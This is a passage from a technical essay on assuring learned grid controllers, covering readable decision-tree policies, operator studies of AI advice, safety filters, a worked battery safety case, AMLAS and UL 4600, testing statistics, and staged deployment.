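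The reviewer can also see that the battery's charge is not among the inputs, so the tree may call for 30 MW from an empty battery. Another visible gap is that none of the tree's tests checks whether the grid would survive the next failure, so the tree relieves overloads without making the city N-1 secure. After a switching action, for example, line A might carry 76 MW and line B 89 MW. Both are within their limits, but if either tripped, the other would have to carry 165 MW.

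Another fault is harder to notice, because each branch looks sensible by itself and the problem appears only when someone follows the tree over several steps. Suppose line B is out of service and line A is carrying 96 MW. The battery starts and reduces the flow on line A to 66 MW. Five minutes later the answer to the first question is "no", so the tree turns the battery off and the flow returns to 96 MW. The battery will switch on and off every five minutes until demand falls.

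An engineer who finds this fault can easily fix it. The tree could keep the battery running until the flow on line A falls below 60 MW, which means the flow would be below 90 MW without the battery. A neural network with the same fault would need retraining and a full new set of tests.

However, a reviewer cannot tell from reading the tree whether the switching action moves 20 MW, because that depends on the rest of the network. The tree also contains nothing about voltage, and it doesn't show whether the 94 MW reading is an hour old or whether line A can safely carry only 90 MW in hot, still weather. The reviewer needs power-flow studies and good measurements to answer these questions, just as for an opaque policy.

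### Emergencies and size

A tree can agree closely with its teacher on average and still fail in the few states that matter most. If emergencies make up 1% of the test data, a tree that matches its teacher in every ordinary state but never in an emergency scores 99%. Limiting the tree to 100 leaves can make this more likely, because a leaf that covers a common situation usually removes more errors than one that covers a rare one. Collecting stressed states and weighting them, as VIPER does, reduces the problem, but an assessor should still ask for separate results for ordinary congestion, single outages and multiple outages. These results should show what happened to the grid, since the teacher may also have been wrong.

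Larger trees can cover more situations but are harder to read. At five minutes per leaf, a reviewer would need about a day to read Dmitruka and Freivalds' single tree and about four working years to read their forest, which has roughly 95,000 leaves. Even then the reviewer would not know the policy, because the forest's action depends on all 100 trees together.

A decision tree with 100 leaves can choose at most 100 different actions, which may limit the approach on bigger grids. Dogoulis and Cordy's controller could have 66,978 to choose from. A hundred well-chosen actions might be enough, as two nearly were on the small grid, but nobody can assume this in advance. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress summary of the AI4REALNET project up to September 2025, mentions work that combines reinforcement learning with decision trees. It also mentions an agent trained by imitation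 that outperformed other learned controllers, but gives no tree sizes or performance figures for either.

### What operators do with recommendations and explanations

Few studies have tested AI advice with people who run grids. The most realistic comes from the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, whose GridOptions tool suggests ways to relieve congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It shows operators several strategies and the line loadings that would result from each, so they can compare options instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. The operators make every decision and carry it out themselves, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

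Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed a set of tasks in the control room, four of them without help. Three also rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and reported almost no workload. Trust among the eight was moderate, at 69 out of 100.

Viebahn and colleagues point out that the test never included a poor suggestion from the AI, so it can't show whether the operators would have caught one. The operators sometimes skipped the final step of opening a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching, because they already knew what it would be. This is normal for experts, but that step is where they would be most likely to notice a wrong switching instruction.

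An earlier American experiment found the opposite problem, with the participant often disregarding a neural network's recommendations. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had a research engineer with control-room experience solve six scenarios both with and without the recommendations, in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The engineer performed about the same either way.

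Some of the reasons were mundane. The tool identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name, and its advice often differed from normal operating practice. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that making a tool more transparent may not be enough to earn trust, and that developers should also improve its advice. The experiment had only one participant and used an early prototype, so it is mainly useful for showing what can go wrong. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) calls this person a pilot participant.

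Neither study compared advice with and without an explanation, so evidence about that has to come from other fields. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received AI predictions with explanations did much better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the same kind of predictions without explanations. The second comparison is more relevant here, and it covered 7,706 participants. A gain of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people given only predictions, where 50% would mean no benefit. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, which Haag could not distinguish from zero.

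Advice can also make experts less careful. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) asked pilots to choose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover and the airline preferred it, but the airport was running out of capacity. With no AI support, one pilot out of eight chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Six out of eight did so when they received a recommendation, as did four and three pilots with two other designs of the AI support. The groups were too small to measure the effect reliably, but its direction is worrying for any plan that relies on an operator to catch the controller's mistakes.

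Explanations sometimes prevent this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested explanations that highlighted or described a route through a maze, found by an AI that was wrong one time in five. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that factory workers inspected electronic products better when a heatmap showed which part of the image had influenced the AI. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, a study of spacecraft faults, detailed explanations helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain. But in *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (2026), Roch, Sievers and colleagues question how well current explanations work for cybersecurity decisions.

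The results may be mixed because only some explanations make an answer easier to check. A person can follow a highlighted route through a maze much faster than they can find one, and can look directly at a highlighted scratch. A grid operator can't check a proposed switching action this way from a list of SHAP scores. It would be more useful to show the operator how much power each line would carry after the switching, and how much it would carry if another line then failed, even though this wouldn't explain how the policy reached its decision. GridOptions already provides some of this information.

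Operators may also get worse at checking as controllers take over more of the work. For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed and surveyed people who work in or design power-system control rooms. They expected automation to make operators' work more passive, which would cause difficulties when a system failed. Svensson recommends regular training in manual operation and calls for research into how transparent automated systems are. Even a clear explanation will not help much if the operator reading it is out of practice at manual operation.

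### Whether a filtered policy needs to be readable

With a safety filter, a certifier may not need to understand the policy. A certifier should usually prefer a neural network behind a well-tested filter to a decision tree without one. The filter checks what each action would do to the grid, which a reviewer could not learn by reading the example tree. For controllers that act within a second, filters and stability proofs also seem more worthwhile than explanations that nobody will have time to read.

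Readability still has some value when a filter checks the controller's actions. The filter passes any action within its limits, so it would not stop a controller from wearing out circuit breakers with unnecessary switching or always calling on the same expensive generator. A reviewer could find these patterns in a decision tree, and could also estimate which leaves will lead to the most vetoes and so how heavily the policy will depend on the filter.

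A utility has little reason to install a neural network if a decision tree derived from it performs as well, as one did in Dmitruka and Freivalds' test. The choice is harder if the tree performs worse, because a policy that let the grid fail twice as often would be easier to review but worse for the utility's customers.

A tree could save the most work during retraining, but only if the utility plans for it. Fitting a new tree to slightly different data can change the first test and everything below it, in which case the reviewer has to start again. The utility could instead keep the tests and actions fixed and let retraining adjust only the thresholds, for example from 95 MW to 92 MW. NERC does not treat a lower arming threshold as a functional modification, so a reliability coordinator might reasonably accept such changes without a full review. The coordinator would probably want to agree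 on a range for each threshold first.

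## What would a safety case for a learned grid controller contain?

Filters, proofs and readable policies each give a certifier some evidence, and a safety case combines that evidence into one argument about a particular controller in a particular place. The example here is an invented region whose wind farms export their surplus over two identical lines, A and B. A learned controller sets a battery's output to relieve overloads.

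### The region and its battery

Each line can carry 60 MW continuously, so the N-1 criterion would normally limit exports to 60 MW. A 12 MW battery raises that limit. If line B trips while the region is exporting 69 MW, line A carries all 69 MW, 15% above its rating. The battery then charges at 9 MW or more, which brings line A back to 60 MW or less.

The figures follow French practice. *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) reports that the French operator RTE tolerates a 15% overload for one minute and a 10% overload for five. RTE planned three batteries of 12 MW and 24 MWh, each with a local controller that sends new orders every five seconds, according to *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*.

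RTE's controllers of this kind are autonomous but not learned. They repeatedly solve an optimisation problem based on equations that engineers wrote. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, places them between protection relays and the control room. The French energy regulator, CRE (2025), counted 15 NAZA controllers at the end of 2024, up from three at the end of 2022, and set a target of 50 more by the end of 2028.

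The example has only two lines to keep the arithmetic simple. A fixed rule would be enough for a zone that small, and a utility should use one. The test zone in *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) had 22 lines and 11 sites where the operator could cut wind or solar output, and an action that relieves one line can overload its neighbour. A learned controller might be worthwhile there, but it would have to outperform the French controller.

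### The permitted range

The controller may act only while all of these conditions hold:

- Both lines are in service, or one has just tripped.
- Exports before any trip are no more than 69 MW.
- The battery has at least 12 MWh of empty capacity, enough to absorb 9 MW for 80 minutes.
- Line readings are less than ten seconds old and agree with a second set of meters.
- The link that tells wind farms to cut their output is working.

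*Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) asks who or what handles an autonomous system's departure from its approved environment. Here, separate software would cap exports at 60 MW, a level at which the region is N-1 secure without the battery. That safe state makes the region a sensible first place to try a learned controller. But the cap takes time to take effect, and the region is exposed if a line trips before then.

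### Four ways to fail

The controller could take the wrong action, such as discharging the battery at 12 MW after line B trips. Line A would then carry 81 MW, 35% more than its rating. The controller could also do nothing, leaving line A at 69 MW until protection disconnects it and the region loses its last connection.

An order that arrives after 70 seconds is too late to help. The case therefore includes a backup, a fixed rule that cuts wind output if the battery has not responded. In their paper on zones, Straub and colleagues estimate that such a cut takes 45 seconds, so the backup has to send its order within 15 seconds of the trip. In their paper on line temperature, they allow a minute for the cut, which would make the backup too late. The owner has to measure the real delay before relying on the backup. If it is a minute, the owner could limit exports to 66 MW, where the overload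 after a trip is 10% and line A can carry it for five minutes.

If the controller and the backup share a meter, corrupted data could cause both to fail. For example, if the meter freezes at 34.5 MW, the power line A carried before the trip, neither will detect the overload. The backup therefore needs its own meter.

### The claim and its evidence

The top-level claim is that, within the permitted range, the controller and its backup together fail less than once in a million hours (about 114 years) to relieve an overload in time. Machine learning can't settle whether customers should accept that rate, so the owner and its regulator have to decide.

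If one of the lines trips about twice a year while exports are above 60 MW, the combined system must fail on no more than one trip in 228. The owner could meet this target with a controller that fails on one trip in 10 and a simpler, more reliable backup that fails on one in 25. If their failures were independent, the two would fail together on one trip in 250.

| Hazard | Sub-claim | Main evidence |
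|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The filter blocks any order that would worsen an overload or push exports above 69 MW | Code review, and tests of the filter with deliberately bad orders |
| No action | The backup orders a cut in wind output within 10 seconds if the battery has not responded | Tests with the controller switched off |
| Late action | Every order leaves within two seconds of the reading | Worst-case timing on the installed computer |
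| Corrupted data | Frozen or contradictory readings hand control to the backup | Tests with faulty signals, and wiring checks that the meters are separate |

The first sub-claim depends on the filter's model, so the case also needs evidence that the model matches the region. A proof about the policy, or a readable policy, could strengthen the claim that the controller misses no more than one trip in 10, but neither would help with the frozen meter.

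### What AMLAS and UL 4600 require

Two publications can help an owner build this argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a free, voluntary process from the University of York. Each of its six stages has a template for the corresponding part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a car's emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of evidence.

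The first stage assigns the learned component its share of the safety requirements. For the battery, that might be "order enough charging after either line trips". The second stage turns this requirement into a testable one, such as ordering at least the required amount of charging within two seconds. The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Dangerous line trips occur in about one hour in 4,380, so balanced training data would have to include far more of them than the region's records do.

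In the fourth stage, developers train the model and log their choices. In the fifth, other people verify it on data that the developers did not use. In the sixth, deployment, the owner has to monitor the assumptions behind the model, plan a response to its likely errors, and test it inside the whole system.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes its starting requirements are correct, so the owner has to justify the one-in-a-million target and the wind farms' 45-second delay elsewhere. It was also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples.

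*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, where the controller generates its own data by acting. The adapted version replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and keeps the verification plan secret from the developers.

In one example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials and passed the vehicle because it reached the goal in 60.2% of them and averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to an obstacle. Its success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so it failed.

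The developers' result was weak evidence even before that. With 1,000 trials, a score of 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been below 60%. An average of 15.9 steps also doesn't show that every mission stayed under 20. A safety case for the battery that reported only the average time to relieve line A would have the same flaw.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. UL says it covers fully autonomous systems that move, and expects later standards to adapt it to specialised uses. Because a grid battery is stationary, its owner could use the standard's methods but could not sensibly claim to conform to it.

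Fratrik and Nneji (2020) summarise its structure as claims about what "safe" means, arguments for believing them, and data to support the arguments. The standard also provides long lists of hazards to consider, so a team has to explain why it left any out. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

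UL 4600's most useful idea for a grid is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether the safety case still holds in service. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard makes these indicators mandatory. Some give early warning, such as the number of stale meter readings each week. Others count harm directly, such as overloads that lasted longer than a minute.

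### How much can testing show?

The 95% bound for failure-free tests, 3 divided by their number, has an equivalent for hours of operation. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T independent hours is e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. The bound is therefore

λ < 3 ÷ T.

Showing that a controller's failure rate is below one in a million per hour takes three million hours of failure-free operation, or about 342 years. One failure during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) acknowledges that relying on failure-free operation alone may require an infeasible amount of testing. Engineers can shorten the testing in several ways, but each adds an assumption.

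**Simulation** can replace years of operation with hours of computing. At the speed Pan and colleagues reported for their generator task, simulating three million hours in five-second steps would take about 11 hours, although a more detailed simulation would be slower. It also assumes that the simulated grid goes wrong in the same ways as the real one. Suppose the simulator leaves out a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours and that neither the controller nor the backup can ever handle. Three million simulated hours could pass without a failure even though the true failure rate was ten times the target.

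**Importance sampling** makes dangerous events more common in simulation and corrects for this afterwards. In a simple version for the battery, every simulated hour includes a dangerous line trip. Each failure then counts as only 1/4,380 of a failure, because real trips are that much rarer. The number of failure-free trips needed is

3,000,000 ÷ 4,380 ≈ 685.

This greatly reduces the testing needed, but it assumes the owner knows how often lines trip. If lines actually trip four times a year, the real failure rate could be twice what the test seems to show. It also assumes the controller is harmless in the other hours, which needs separate evidence.

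A fleet of similar devices accumulates operating hours faster than a single device. Two hundred batteries with the same controller would reach three million hours in 1.7 years. However, a storm can affect many of them at once. If the batteries are in ten groups of 20, and every battery in a group always meets the same conditions, the fleet may provide only ten independent records and need 34 years. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops ways to make cautious claims when tests are related. The owner also has to show that batteries elsewhere are connected to similar grids.

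**Earlier evidence** can also reduce the testing needed. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states their confidence before the test, then calculates the result under the most pessimistic assumption consistent with it. Suppose design reviews and proofs have made an assessor 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in ten million hours. The most pessimistic assumption is that the other 10% of belief lies just above the target of one in a million. About 830,000 failure-free hours would then make the assessor 95% confident that the controller meets the target.

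That is still 95 years for one battery. An assessor who began 95% sure would need no test hours, so the question becomes whether that initial confidence was justified. The method is helpful when separate evidence supports the starting figure, but it can also hide the fact that the figure is a guess.

Splitting the claim between the controller and its backup reduces the evidence needed the most. Thirty failure-free trips would support a failure rate below one in 10 for the controller, and 75 would support one below one in 25 for the backup, each with 95% confidence, which gives at least 90% confidence in both together. Waiting for 30 real trips would take 15 years, but engineers could feed the signals of a false trip into the installed controller and let the battery actually charge. This is safe while both lines are in service, because charging only reduces their load. The false trips don't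 test the meters, and splitting the claim assumes that the controller and backup fail independently.

### Giving the controller authority in stages

An owner can gather evidence while limiting what a mistake could do. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Entry test | Fallback | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Process recorded data | Finished hazard analysis and a fixed software version | None needed | Unsafe orders that the filter passes |
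| Shadow running | Process live data, with its orders disconnected | 685 simulated trips without a failure | Existing control, with exports capped at 60 MW | Late orders, or live data unlike the training data |
| Advice with approval | Recommend when to charge and discharge | Three months of shadow running, including a storm | The operator's own plan | Operators have to correct more than one plan in ten |
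| Narrow limits | Charge at up to 3 MW, with exports up to 63 MW | 30 false trips handled by the controller and 75 by the backup | Cut in wind output, then the 60 MW cap | Any unexplained use of the backup |
| Wider limits | Use all 12 MW, with exports up to 69 MW | A year within narrow limits, and a measured wind-farm delay of 45 seconds or less | The same cut, ordered within 10 seconds | Any overload longer than a minute, or an indicator outside its range |

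Replay cannot test how the controller's actions would affect the grid, because the recording does not respond to them. If the controller orders 5 MW of charging, the recorded flow on line A does not change. Shadow running, which AMLAS also suggests, has the same limit, but it does test the controller's timing and its handling of real measurements.

The advice stage can't test the emergency response either, since no operator can approve an order in the 15 seconds available. It can show whether the controller plans sensibly, for example whether it empties the battery before a windy night. But operators may approve plans too readily, so a high approval rate is only modest evidence that the plans are sensible.

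The first real test of autonomy therefore has narrow limits. At 63 MW of exports, losing line B would leave line A only 5% over its rating. The battery needs to absorb just 3 MW, and if it fails, the backup has five minutes to act instead of one. The region can export 3 MW more, and its operators learn how the controller behaves when its actions affect the grid.

The operator on shift should be able to restore the 60 MW cap without asking the vendor or a manager. Wind farms lose income whenever the cap is restored, so the owner should agree to the triggers beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to explain a warning away.

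### When the grid or the model changes

The region can leave its approved range even if no one changes the controller. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned controller that cuts generation to relieve local networks. In simulation with accurate grid data, the controller reduced the total size of limit violations by 98.9%, and noisy measurements made almost no difference. Errors in the grid model reduced its performance more, although it still removed most violations. This suggests that an owner should monitor the model's accuracy at least as closely as measurement quality.

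The software can use the battery to check its model of the network. With both lines in service, each extra megawatt of charging should take half a megawatt off each line. If a 4 MW change in charging repeatedly changes the flow on line A by 1.4 MW instead of 2 MW, the network has probably changed. Someone may have closed a switch or connected a new line without updating the model. Wind output also changes the line flows from minute to minute, so the software would have to average many readings before switching to the 60 MW cap.

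Other people's controllers can change the grid too. In *AI Risks for Energy Networks*, Altabev and Haben (2024) warn that algorithms with conflicting aims could cause oscillations or reinforce each other's errors. Controllers with identical aims could also cause oscillations. Suppose a second company installs the same battery and controller in the region. After a trip, both controllers detect a 9 MW overload, and each battery absorbs 9 MW. Line A's flow drops to 51 MW, both batteries stop charging, and the flow returns to 69 MW. The first controller's safety case would need revision even though its software had not changed.

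Retraining raises the question of when a changed model becomes a new system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. If the owner retrains every month, each version gets about 730 hours of service, which is only enough to show that it fails less than once in 243 hours. Hours from earlier versions count only if the owner can argue that the new version is no worse.

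European rail rules set criteria for judging how much a change matters. *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI* (Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa) lists them as the consequences of failure, novelty, complexity, how well the owner can monitor and reverse the change, and the combined effect of earlier changes that seemed minor. New weights for the battery controller do fairly well on most of these, because the filter and backup limit the consequences and an operator can reload the old file. For monthly retraining, the combined effect matters most, since twelve small changes could add up to a very different policy.

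The rail rules leave the weighting to expert judgement. For the battery, a reasonable minimum would be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, with the same inputs and limits | Replay, all 685 simulated trips, a period of shadow running, and the 30 false trips |
| New sensor or input | The same, plus the tests with corrupted data |
| New line, generator or nearby controller | Grid studies, the permitted range, then the simulated trips |
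| New filter or backup | Every test whose result depended on it |

A new version should also return to narrow limits before it gets full authority. AMLAS requires its deployment stage for every update.

The owner can apply these rules only to changes it knows about. Ampyx Cyber notes that a vendor may switch on a new feature in an approved product, or an employee may connect it to a new data source, without filing a change request. NERC's CIP-010 baseline might not record either change. The IET recommends extending configuration control to data, AI algorithms and third-party code, which would cover more of these changes.

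### Can a safety case become an exercise in persuasion?

The people who write a safety case usually want approval, and they start from the conclusion that the system is safe. They can easily collect evidence for that conclusion and not look for evidence against it. A long document full of diagrams may then reassure everyone even though nobody has tested the claim.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for decades. They had missed serious design flaws that a careful analysis should have found.

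One reply is independent review. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the hidden verification plan found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. Reviewers can also catch errors in the argument. As printed, the paper's formal requirements swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense, so this is probably an error in the write-up, but the same error in a real specification could lead a verifier to approve a dangerous controller.

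Independent assessment is not always strong, however. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, but the review also criticised the adviser's work. UL 4600 requires a self-audit and an independent assessment, but Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may be an employee of the company. For the battery, the reviewer should at least have the raw test data, a budget for tests they choose, and the power to stop the controller from moving to the next stage.

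Another reply is to write the evidence against the claim into the case. For the battery, such a list might begin:

- The estimate of two dangerous trips a year comes from a decade with few severe storms.
- The false trips bypassed the meters, so they did not test the most likely source of corrupted data.
- The controller and the backup use separate meters but share a power supply.
- Shadow running covered one winter, and a new solar farm will connect next spring.

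For each objection, the owner has to provide new evidence, narrow the permitted range, or name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Approval should wait until someone fixes the shared power supply, because the calculation assumes that the controller and its backup fail independently. A team can still leave out objections it would rather not face, so the reviewer should be able to add objections, and only the reviewer should be able to close them.
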